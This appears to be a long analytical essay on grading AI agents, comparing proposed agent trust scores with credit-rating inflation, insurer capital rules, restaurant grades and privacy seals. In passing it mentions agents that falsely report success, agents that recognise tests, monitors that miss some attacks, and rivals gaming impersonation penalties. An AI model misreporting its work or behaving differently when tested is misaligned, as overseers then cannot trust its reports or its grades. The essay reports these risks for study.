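In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together. In 18,000 trials, one agent did part of a job and handed it to another. When both ran on the same small model from the French company Mistral, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one did. Each agent failed about 38% of the time, so if their failures had been independent, that figure would have been only about 23%. The handoff explains part of the difference, because bad work by the first agent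 can spoil the second agent's work. But when agents on the same model worked separately, the figure was still 83 to 85%.

Suppose a company has one agent pay invoices and another check them, and each misses 5% of the fraudulent ones. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of fraudulent invoices get past both. If 90% of the fraudulent invoices that get past at least one agent get past both, the figure rises to 4.7%. The second agent then adds almost no protection, even if both agents deserve an A.

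Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model for one agent weakened the link between the two agents' failures in every arrangement tested. Choosing that model from a different company didn't reliably weaken the link further. The link also persisted with better models. In a smaller set of trials with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the two agents failed only 2% and 6% of the time, but the overlap was 29%, compared with about 1% if their failures were independent. The 29% figure is based on only 33 shared failures and again includes the effect of the handoff.

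Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models without building agents from them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because good models miss only the hard questions, which often have one tempting wrong answer.

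Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern when seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. After allowing for each model's response to the gap between price and true value, they found that more capable models traded more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the remaining variance. The 21 pairs compared came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

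The results also depend heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 among most of its models over 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Anthropic's and Google's models therefore looked very similar in one study and almost independent in the other. A grader would have to measure how alike two models are on the work the buyer wants done, rather than publish one number for all tasks.

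### What re-testing and logging can fix

Agents are easier to test than mortgages. A grader can run an agent through the same task a thousand times, then change one condition and run it again, whereas a rating agency could not put the loans of 2006 through a fall in house prices to see what happened. Customers can also log what the agent does after testing. The Cloud Security Alliance planned monthly updates when it launched RiskRubric.

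Re-testing handles random variation and model updates well. A grader can repeat each task, publish the spread of results as well as the average, and test again whenever the model changes. The grader can also give two agents the same tasks and count how often both fail. This is far better than guessing the correlation, as Moody's analysts did.

A grader can also create bad conditions. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As more agents took part, prices stayed closer to the true value. The researchers then told every agent, in the same misleading commentary, that the true value was lower than it seemed. In a market with only AI traders, pricing errors grew to between five and seven times those with random traders. Agents that had been pushing prices in the right direction now often pushed them the wrong way.

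For agents, this is the equivalent of a national fall in house prices, and an ordinary test would have missed it. Testing for such a condition helps only if someone thinks of it first and is then willing to act on the result. Fitch knew in early 2007 that its mortgage model would break down if house prices fell for a long time.

A team that repeatedly checks an agent's success rate and declares the agent reliable as soon as the number looks good will be wrong too often, because it gets many chances to see a lucky result. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a certificate that accounts for this. In simulations, their system wrongly certified no more than 4.7% of agents that fell just short of deserving it. The certificate never expires, however. In one test, the system issued it after 14 tasks and left it in place through 340 failures in a row. This is correct behavior for the method, since the certificate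 describes the evidence at the time of issue, but a grader who used it would need a separate rule for withdrawing grades.

Someone also has to recognise the failures in the logs. An agent that falsely reports success will mislead any system that relies on its reports. Quadri's monitor blocked or flagged 89% of 1,200 test attacks and missed the rest, and flagging an action does not stop it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the United States has no standard, compulsory way to report AI failures. Aviation and medicine have had such reporting systems for decades.

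Repeated testing can't correct for an agent that recognises tests, and it can't show how often graded agents do harm in real use. Logs could help with both problems if customers shared them in a common format and included the number of tasks that went well. Agents do far more tasks in a month than companies issue bonds, so a grader with those logs might collect its 70 failures fairly quickly. But the logs belong mostly to vendors and their customers, who have little reason to publish their failures.

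## What happens when rules and contracts depend on a grade

A doubtful grade does limited harm as long as buyers treat it as one opinion among several. It can do much more harm when laws or rules attach consequences to a private rating, a practice called regulatory reliance. People then need the grade whether or not it is accurate, and a small change in it can force many of them to act at once. Contracts that depend on a grade can have the same effects. Agent trust scores have few such consequences so far, but several schemes would add them.

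### Why a buyer may want an inflated grade

An American life insurer invests its customers' premiums, mostly in bonds. It must also hold capital, which is its owners' money that can absorb losses, and the required amount depends partly on each bond's credit rating. The states, which regulate insurers, coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). A life insurer must hold about $1.5 million in capital for a $100 million bond rated BBB, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. It must hold more than twice as much if the bond is rated BB+ or BB.

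Suppose two bonds have the same risk and pay the same interest, but one has an accurate BB rating and the other an inflated BBB. With $3 million of capital, an insurer could hold $200 million of the second bond but less than $100 million of the first. The inflated rating lets the insurer's owners expand the business or pay themselves more. Policyholders are less protected because less capital backs their policies, and they have no say in which bonds the insurer buys.

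Buyers usually have a reason to resist inflated ratings, since they lose money when a bond defaults. The capital rule gives buyers a reason to welcome inflated ratings, even if they know the true risk. Banks had a similar reason before the 2008 crisis. Harris, Opp and Opp (2010) note in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* that banks had to hold five times as much in reserve against a BBB+ security as against a AAA one.

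### The "regulatory license"

The idea that a rating works as a "regulatory license" to sell to regulated investors goes back to Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). Partnoy later supported it with history. Credit rating was a small and fairly unprofitable business until the mid-1970s, when statutes and rules began to refer to recognised agencies' ratings. The agencies then became more profitable and, in Partnoy's view, less informative. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence by itself because the agencies had also just begun to charge issuers.

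The same idea might explain a puzzle raised by Harris and colleagues. Many of the institutions that bought AAA mortgage securities had also created such securities and knew how the agencies worked, so it is odd that they would trust the ratings. In the paper's model, buyers don't need to trust a AAA rating, because it reduces the capital they must hold even if everyone knows that the agency has barely looked at the security.

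A simplified example with invented figures shows how this changes the agency's behaviour. The agency can rate 100 securities, half of them good and half bad. Each good security that investors buy creates $10,000 of value, each bad one they buy destroys $12,000, and the agency collects the net value as fees. Studying a security to find out whether it is good costs $2,000 if the security is simple and $4,000 if it is complex.

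The agency can study all 100 and rate only the good ones AAA, or it can rate them all AAA without studying any. The table shows the agency's profit as a capital rule makes each AAA rating more valuable to investors.

| What the rule adds to the value of a AAA | Profit from studying simple securities | Profit from studying complex securities | Profit from rating everything AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
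| $3,000 | $450,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| $6,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| $9,000 | $750,000 | $550,000 | $800,000 |

The agency stops studying complex securities once capital relief exceeds $4,000, and simple ones once it exceeds $8,000. At $9,000, investors know that the securities lose $1,000 on average, but the capital relief more than makes up for the loss. Teaching investors to distrust ratings would therefore not help, although it would in the model of Bolton and colleagues, where rating inflation depends on investors trusting the ratings.

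In the full model, the agency can also choose how carefully to study securities. Below the threshold, a more valuable AAA rating leads it to study them less carefully if there are many bad securities and a few exceptionally good ones, and more carefully in the opposite case. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Opp, Opp and Harris show that a rule favouring high ratings always increases the number of highly rated securities, whatever its effect on the accuracy of ratings.

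Harris and colleagues point out that about 60% of CDOs were rated AAA, compared with 1% of corporate bonds, as the model predicts for complex securities. This is suggestive at best, since issuers cut pools into tranches in order to produce AAA securities.

### Private letter ratings at life insurers

A better test began in 2017, when the NAIC proposed new capital charges for life insurers' bonds. The old rules had six categories, and every bond from AAA to A− carried the same charge, 0.39% of its value. The new rules took effect at the end of 2021 and have 20 categories. The charge is now 0.16% for a AAA bond and 1.02% for an A− bond, so each higher grade in that range reduces the capital an insurer must hold.

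Insurers were also buying more bonds with private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. Regulators apply the same capital charges to these bonds as to bonds with equivalent public ratings. US life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. The three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller, specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000.

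Insurers that use private ratings say they do so to protect confidential information. *Market Knows Best*, by Drexler and Polacek (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tested this by comparing insurers facing large increases in their capital charges with those facing small ones. Both groups should value confidentiality equally, but the insurers facing large increases turned to private ratings more. Among large insurers, the difference appeared as early as 2018, three years before the new charges applied.

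Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, also found that the insurers most exposed to the reform bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. Among bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter, those with private ratings carried capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than those with public ratings. The reform appeared to make the exposed insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for inflated private ratings.

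But the reform explains only part of the boom. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that the reform created $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately placed, privately rated debt by the end of 2024, equal to about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers held. Zawacki (2026) attributes the growth to the expansion of private lending and insurers' search for higher returns.

### How inflated the private ratings are

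*Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, compares private and public ratings by counting impairments. An impairment is a write-down an insurer makes when it no longer expects a bond to pay in full. The Royal Gazette and Institutional Investor both reported that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired as publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Agencies still downgraded the privately rated bonds less often.

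The Columbia researchers estimated the gap at two to three notches (single steps on a rating scale), so a private BBB would be about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. They also estimated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if the ratings matched the bonds' performance. Loss rates were still below 1%, but those were fairly good years for borrowers.

Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than similar bonds with the same public rating. Public BBB− bonds paid 1.20 points more than public A− bonds, which are rated three notches higher. Investors were therefore treating a private rating as if it were about three notches too high.

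Part of this extra interest compensates buyers because bonds with private ratings are harder to resell, not because they are more likely to default. An insurer selling a whole issue would have to offer the buyer roughly another half point of interest. Ratings don't claim to measure how easily a bond can be resold, so this part isn't rating inflation, although the secrecy of the rating may be one reason the bonds are hard to resell. On defaults alone, Drexler and Polacek found an average gap of 0.5 percentage points, or about one notch. Among the safer half of the bonds, the gap was 1.3 points, or about three notches.

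The average also covers very different groups. The extra interest was 2.22 points for publicly issued bonds with a private rating, but only 0.59 for private placements, which a company sells directly to a few investors. For asset-backed private placements, it was too small to distinguish from zero. An insurer that holds ordinary private placements could therefore fairly object to the three-notch figure.

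Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for the interest rate, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults. Buyers had priced the risk about correctly, even though the private ratings were little help in predicting which bonds would default. Drexler and Polacek conclude that inflated ratings are mainly a problem for regulators, who still use them to set capital requirements. This is close to what Partnoy, as well as Harris and colleagues, would expect, because informed buyers were paying for ratings that gave them little information.

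Drexler and Polacek note that these ratings were inflated even though investors paid for them, which also complicates the case for having investors pay. The investors were insurers, and stricter ratings would have required them to hold more capital.

Publicity might have restrained the agencies. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) presents a model in which market prices expose an agency's mistakes, which gives the agency a reason to be accurate. But outsiders can compare prices with ratings only if they can see the ratings.

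*The transformation of the life insurance industry* (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, also raised the alarm. It warned that ratings on private loans at US insurers may have been systematically inflated and that insurers might have to sell off assets in a crisis, according to *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (Harris and Healy, 2025).

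The NAIC had earlier made its own comparison, using 109 securities that its staff had rated before an agency rated them privately. The private ratings were about three notches higher on average. Small agencies differed from the staff by 3.01 notches and large ones by 1.9, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. In 17 cases the private rating moved a security from junk to investment grade. After the industry complained, the NAIC withdrew the report for "further editorial work" and has not published a new version. The sample was probably unrepresentative, since an insurer has most reason to seek a second rating when the first seems too low.

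### KBRA's reply

Three agencies issue most of the private ratings that life insurers use: Egan-Jones, Morningstar DBRS and Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA). Morningstar called the Columbia study's conclusions "severely flawed". KBRA published a full rebuttal, in which Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) made seven objections:

1. An impairment is an accounting entry, not a default or a downgrade. A bond can have any one of these without the others.
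2. The study counts a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million dollars, and impairments are rare in any case.
3. Nobody observed a gap of two notches. The researchers inferred it from impairment rates, using a small sample of publicly rated bonds as the yardstick.
4. The capital estimate lowers every private rating by two notches, but the evidence is strongest for bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of private ratings.
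5. The study suggests that the smaller agencies have less experienced analysts, but its staffing data may be incomplete, and it does not connect experience with accuracy. The large agencies had many experienced analysts before 2008.
6. The data do not show which agency rated each bond, so the study can't tell whether the problem lies with one firm or all of them.
7. The claim that ratings are worse when the market can't check them relies on a very small number of bonds with both a private and a public rating.

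Cox and colleagues add that the result is small even if every assumption is right. They estimate the extra capital at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the industry's capital. The industry's capital ratio, which compares insurers' capital with a regulatory minimum, would fall from 868% to 830%.

KBRA sells these ratings, but several of its points are good. The sixth point is probably the best, because fixing a few careless agencies would require a different remedy than fixing a bad system. The fourth is also a fair criticism of the $4.5 billion estimate.

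The Chicago study, published three months later, answers some of the others. It measured defaults instead of impairments, counting a bond as defaulted when an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category. It still found a gap, but among different bonds. Each year, 0.43% of privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted, compared with 0.09% of publicly rated ones. Below investment grade, the rates were almost the same, at 0.80% for privately rated bonds and 0.87% for publicly rated ones.

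This weakens KBRA's claim that the problem is confined to the riskiest tenth, but it also conflicts with the Columbia results that KBRA relied on. The two studies measured different events, and the Chicago study had only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds, so neither settles where the inflation is worst. Several methods indicate that private ratings are too high on average, but the size of the error is much less certain.

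The small effect on total capital is reassuring for now. But some insurers hold more than 20% of their rated credit in privately rated assets, so we can't infer much about them from an industry average. The sample also contains no long recession, and good results before a recession may not last. The AAA mortgage securities still had an excellent default record in September 2007, before the recession began.

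### Agent scores as thresholds

The rules that would attach the most precise consequences to agent scores exist only as drafts. Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, proposes that a "trust authority" score each agent from 0 to 100 and that the score determine how much the agent may spend:

| Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day |
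|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | $0 | $0 |
| 20–39 | $10 | $50 |
| 40–59 | $100 | $500 |
| 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft from March 2026 with an expiry date of September 26, and it has no formal standing at the IETF.

In the AGTP-TRUST draft, an agent's authority depends on its trust tier, which reflects proof of identity, not behaviour. A top-tier agent may make payments and delegate work. A second-tier agent, whose owner has only stated which organisation it belongs to, may do little more than look things up unless it has a further certificate. The draft leaves each business to choose its own cut-offs for the trust score itself. It suggests that a business could send requests from low-scoring agents to a person, give those agents fewer permissions, or refuse to delegate to them.

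Among live or announced products, Ant International's rating and Experian's registry are meant to determine how freely an agent may act. The clearest case of a contract that depends on a grade is probably ElevenLabs' insurance cover, which the company credited to its AIUC-1 certificate. Large customers could also require a grade in their purchasing terms, as they did with SOC 2 audits, but there seems to be no public example for agents yet.

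No law seems to refer to a private grade for AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires an outside body to assess some high-risk systems, but that body checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements and does not issue a grade. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, came closer. It proposed giving developers some protection in lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their AI.

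Contracts may be safer than laws in this respect. An insurer that offers a discount for agents with an A loses money if the A is undeserved, so it has a reason to check the grader or drop it. A regulator doesn't get that warning because it loses no money on a bad grade. Rules also change slowly, and the NAIC worked for nearly a decade on its new capital charges. But the discount would also make the buyer want an A, just as the capital rule makes an insurer want a BBB. The vendor and the buyer would then both prefer a lenient grader, and only the insurer would have a reason to object.

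Reliance is also hard to undo, as Partnoy warns. Many institutions kept using credit ratings mechanically after Congress told regulators to remove them from federal rules. A company that has built an agent's score into its payment software might be just as slow to take it out.

### Cliff effects

A threshold can turn a small change in a grade into a large change in what people do, which is called a cliff effect. Under the old insurance rules, a six-notch downgrade from AAA to A− did not change the capital charge on a $100 million bond, but a one-notch downgrade from BBB− to BB+ raised it from $1.26 million to $4.46 million.

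Contracts can also turn a downgrade into a sudden, large obligation. The insurance company AIG had agreed to give its trading partners more collateral if its credit rating fell. When all three large agencies downgraded it on September 15, 2008, the partners became entitled to billions of dollars that AIG did not have. The Federal Reserve rescued it the next day.

Investors might sell a downgraded bond because they have learned something bad about it, or because a rule makes it expensive to keep. Research that Gschossmann and colleagues cite suggests that the rule matters. Insurers sold downgraded corporate bonds at distressed prices when capital rules put them under pressure. After regulators removed the capital requirements for mortgage securities, insurers kept more of the downgraded ones.

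Buyers may withdraw even without a downgrade. When the NAIC proposed letting its staff overrule agencies' ratings, insurers began to avoid debt rated by smaller agencies, according to *NAIC proposal sees insurers snub debt rated by smaller agencies*. Bankers said some companies found it much harder to raise money, although NAIC staff had not yet overruled any ratings under the proposal.

Smaller steps make a slight drop in score less damaging. In Sharif's table, an agent that falls from 80 to 75 has its payment limit cut from $50,000 to $1,000. If the limit instead rose smoothly, by about 22% for each point between 60 and 80, the same fall would leave the agent with about $19,000. But vendors would then have a reason to fight for every point, because each one would change the limit. The NAIC made a similar tradeoff when it replaced six categories with 20.

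Under Sharif's scoring rules, one drop in an agent's score could also lead to more. An agent that scores 81 might regularly pay a supplier $5,000. On a busy day it makes more than ten payments in a minute, which counts as an anomaly and lowers its score by 5 points. Its limit is now $1,000, so its next three payments to the supplier are blocked, and it loses another 2 points for each. Three attempts near or above the limit within an hour also seem to meet the draft's definition of "probing", which lowers the score by 15 more. The agent is now at 55 and may spend $100 at a time. It earns half a point for each successful payment, so it needs 50 of them to get back to 80, and the waiting periods between levels add up to at least 44 days.

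This can start even if the agent does nothing unusual. Under the draft, an agent also loses points when someone tries and fails to impersonate it. The penalty is meant to catch stolen identities, but a competitor could use it to push a rival's agent below a threshold unless the trust authority learned to ignore such attempts.

How many businesses withdraw at once depends on how similar their thresholds are. Suppose 1,000 businesses deal with an agent whose score falls from 82 to 78. If all of them require an 80, all of them stop. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 60 and 90, only the 133 or so with thresholds between 78 and 82 stop. Hood's draft allows different thresholds, while Sharif's sets one table for everyone. But even under Hood's draft, many businesses might keep the default setting of the same software and so end up with the same threshold.

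If a grader finds a flaw in a base model and lowers the score of every agent built on it, many agents could fall below a required grade at once. Businesses could then lose many of their agents together, including their backups.

This could happen very quickly. The mortgage downgrades of 2007 spread over months, partly because people had to meet, decide and find buyers. Sharif would require that withdrawing an agent's approval take effect within one second, and would let the trust authority freeze payments by one agent, all of a developer's agents, or every agent in the system. That speed helps if a thief has taken over an agent that can spend $200,000 a day, but it leaves no time to notice that the grader has made a mistake.

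An outage of a grader's computers could also leave every shopping agent without a usable score within half a minute, under Hood's 30-second limit for purchases. Even without an outage, the draft advises graders to update the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes, and a score updated every five minutes would be fresh enough for a purchase only 10% of the time. Sharif partly deals with outages by letting businesses rely on the last known score of an agent they have already verified, while refusing new agents.

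When many investors sell a bond, its price falls, which can force others to sell too. Blocking an agent doesn't cause this spiral because an agent has no market price, and a business can restore access as soon as someone corrects the score. The damage would come from work that stops in the meantime, which could leave invoices unpaid and orders unfilled. Hood's suggestion of sending low-scoring agents' requests to a person would help if one agent lost its grade. If thousands lost theirs on the same afternoon, a business would need enough staff to handle all their requests.

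## How readers understand a letter grade

Software can compare an agent's score with a limit without interpreting it, but a person who sees an A beside a product has to work out what the grade means, usually in a few seconds and without reading how the grader chose it. They can badly misjudge the risk even if the grader made no mistake.

### What a letter leaves out

Suppose a grader gives a C for scores of 70 to 79 and a B for 80 to 89. Agents scoring 79 and 80 get different grades, while agents scoring 80 and 89 get the same one. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the buyer knows nothing else about the agents, the agent scoring 79 is actually better than the one scoring 80 about 44% of the time. Their different grades therefore suggest a clear difference in quality that the scores don't support. The agent scoring 80 is better than the one scoring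 89 only about 10% of the time, yet both get a B.

How much a buyer loses by seeing letter grades instead of exact scores depends on how far apart the agents are. Suppose a buyer is choosing among ten agents whose true scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 100. A random choice gets an agent that scores 75 on average. Choosing the highest exact score raises that average to 95.5, and choosing at random among the agents with the best letter grade raises it to 93.9, if the grades are accurate. The letters therefore provide 92% of the benefit of exact scores. But if all ten agents score in the 80s, they all get a B, and the letters don't help the buyer choose.

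Readers can also misunderstand a numeric score. San Francisco's health inspectors score restaurants from 0 to 100, and the city groups the scores into four categories (0–70, 71–85, 86–90 and 91–100). In *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, Kim and Martin (2021) asked Californians to guess how many restaurants in each score range had a high-risk violation, with a bonus for good guesses. They compared the guesses with 1,770 inspections from early 2018.

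| Health score | Restaurants with a high-risk violation | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 0% | 13% |
| 91–95 | 18% | 14% |
| 86–90 | 27% | 18% |
| 81–85 | 76% | 22% |
| 76–80 | 80% | 27% |
| 71–75 | 91% | 33% |

The city's top category combines restaurants that had no high-risk violations with a group in which 18% had one. But the line between 85 and 86 is well placed, because the share with a violation drops there from 76% to 27%. A category can add information to a number if whoever draws the line knows where the risk changes. Graders of AI agents don't yet have the failure records to find where it changes.

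Participants saw the numbers, so the categories can't explain their errors. Perhaps they read 75 out of 100 as a passable school mark, although more than 99% of the restaurants scored above 70. On average, they would pay $25.54 for a meal at their usual restaurant if it scored at least 96, but only $13.22 if it scored 71 to 75. They understood that lower scores meant higher risk, but greatly underestimated the risk at the lowest-scoring restaurants.

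### One letter, different risks

The credit rating agencies encouraged investors to compare grades across markets. S&P's president told Congress in 2011, "We have always had one scale, a consistent scale". In *Credit ratings across asset classes*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund tested that claim with Moody's data from 1980 to 2010. The journal that published the paper, the Review of Finance, summarised the results for bonds rated A, the third-highest letter:

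| Type of debt | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated bonds | Accuracy ratio, all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal | 0% | −48 points | 0.44 |
| National governments | 0% | −18 points | 0.36 |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 12 points | 0.40 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | −2 points | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 36 points | 0.16 |

Structured securities rated A defaulted about 53 times as often as corporate bonds rated A. No municipal bonds rated A defaulted in the sample, though some outside it may have. Moody's later upgraded far more of these municipal bonds than it downgraded, which suggests that it had been too strict with cities.

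The accuracy ratio measures how well the ratings ranked bonds by risk, and would be zero if Moody's had assigned them at random. An investor who knew that structured finance ratings were too generous could have treated each one as a few steps lower. That would have helped only partly, because the low ratio means the ranking was unreliable too.

Cornaggia and colleagues mainly blame the agencies' incentives. Structured finance, which got the most generous ratings, brought in 2.5 times as much rating revenue as corporate bonds in 2005. They reject opacity as the cause because municipal accounts are also hard to compare, but municipal ratings were not inflated. The data end just after the mortgage collapse, which must account for much of the 26.97%. However, the differences in later upgrades and downgrades also appeared outside the crisis years and remained after the researchers controlled for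 when each bond was issued.

The same problem could arise with a coding agent and a payments agent that both have an A. Suppose an A means no more than one failure per 1,000 tasks, and each agent fails twice in a month of 2,000 tasks. If engineers review the code before anyone uses it, a coding failure might cost $50 of their time. A payment to the wrong account might lose $1,500. The expected monthly loss is then $100 for the coding agent and $3,000 for the payments agent. The coding agent could easily cause the larger loss if the company gave it access to a live database, as Replit's customer did.

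A grader could base the letter on expected losses, but these depend on permissions that the customer sets. It could instead compare each agent only with others of its kind, so that an A would mark, for example, the safest tenth of payments agents. This would suit a company that has already decided to buy a payments agent, but a company still deciding whether to let software make payments needs to know the absolute risk, since even the safest tenth might not be safe enough. The Cloud Security Alliance will have to make this choice when it adjusts RiskRubric's scoring to the type of system, and readers will need to know which meaning it chose.

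### The expectation gap

In auditing, the expectation gap is the difference between what readers think a certificate covers and what was checked. Langenbucher expects this gap to be wider for AI. Buyers who can't judge a system themselves will take any certificate as approval of the whole product, but the firm that issued it may have had only enough access to examine bias, robustness or documentation. New York City, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a bias audit. The audit's measure detects only some forms of discrimination, but a job applicant could easily take the summary as proof that the tool is fair.

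Langenbucher also describes an older case, in which the French manufacturer PIP made breast implants from industrial silicone. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had carried out the assessments for the implants' CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European rules. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a certifier like TÜV had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine individual devices or read the manufacturer's business records. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent. Since courts in two countries disagreed about how much the certificate should have covered, patients could hardly have known how little it did cover.

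There is better data on this problem for website privacy seals. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor. The company's software visited each site, signed up with a fresh email address and installed any programs on offer. A site failed if, for instance, it sent floods of junk mail or distributed spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

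| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy sites among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found that untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal. The result held when he controlled for a site's popularity and when he compared only sites with downloads or email forms. TRUSTe certified Direct Revenue, a company whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent.

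Dishonest sites gain a lot from a seal that is easy to get. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own descriptions of their practices and charged the companies it certified up to $7,999 a year. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. These figures are evidence of effort, but they don't show that certified sites were safer than others. A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and put no limits on spyware or the volume of email, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But Edelman chose these tests because users seemed to treat the seal as a general sign of good business practice, which is the expectation gap Langenbucher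 describes.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and Edelman credits its seal with some value. The evidence for this is thin. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven at the ordinary rate, and that difference could be luck. Among sites with downloads or email forms, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not significantly so. The program also had a backlog and later closed to new applicants. A grader that examines agents thoroughly may have similar trouble keeping up with the market.

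### Grades in restaurant windows

The best-known evidence for simple grades comes from Los Angeles. In late 1997 a hidden-camera television report showed filthy restaurant kitchens, and in January 1998 the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* combined the inspections from 1996 to 1998 with tax records for 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions across California.

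Jin and Leslie found that restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%, more than could be explained by customers switching to cleaner restaurants.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, disputed that the grade cards had reduced illness. They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, so illness was already falling from a peak. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

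In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. That comparison is more relevant because those counties shared the outbreak, so the 20% figure is no longer reliable.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that scores rose because kitchens became cleaner, not just because inspectors became more lenient. Without that evidence, the rise in scores is harder to interpret. A rise in agents' scores after a grader began publishing them would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

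A missing grade is also hard to interpret where display is voluntary. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary restaurant grades from A to D in 2011. Only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with poor results generally disclosed less, but the best A restaurants also disclosed less often than weaker A restaurants. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades partly to set themselves apart. A buyer who assumed that every agent without a grade had something to hide would sometimes reject a very good one.

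### Scores that drift upward

A grade can also lose its meaning over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work and rate them afterwards. The share of perfect five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Filippas and colleagues estimate that lower standards, rather than better work, caused more than half of the increase in scores. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

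The marketplace had also asked employers for private ratings that workers never saw. These fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% gave that worker at least four stars in public. After ten months the site began to publish averages of the private ratings, without revealing which employer gave which rating. The private ratings then started to rise, although the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain the rise, because workers could not tell who had rated them badly. Employers probably did not want to hurt someone's chances of finding work, and each bad rating did more damage as bad ratings became rarer.

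The published version of the study, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), reports rising ratings in five marketplaces but separates inflation from real improvement in only one. People who rate agents may feel less sympathy for software, but they could still hesitate to harm a small developer. Grades from a fixed test can also bunch at the top as agents improve. If 85% of agents have an A, the letter helps a buyer avoid at most 15% of the market. A grader can make the test harder to separate the agents again, but an A from before the change is then not equivalent to an A from after it.

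### Experiments with labels on AI

No experiment seems to have tested how people respond to a letter grade on a working AI agent. The closest may be the study by Erlei and colleagues, in which participants delegated decisions to simulated systems with accuracy labels. Pfeuffer (2025) asked people how much they trusted a hypothetical smart fridge and voice assistant before and after they saw labels with a low, intermediate or higher level. These levels are similar to grades, but participants didn't have to let the products do anything.

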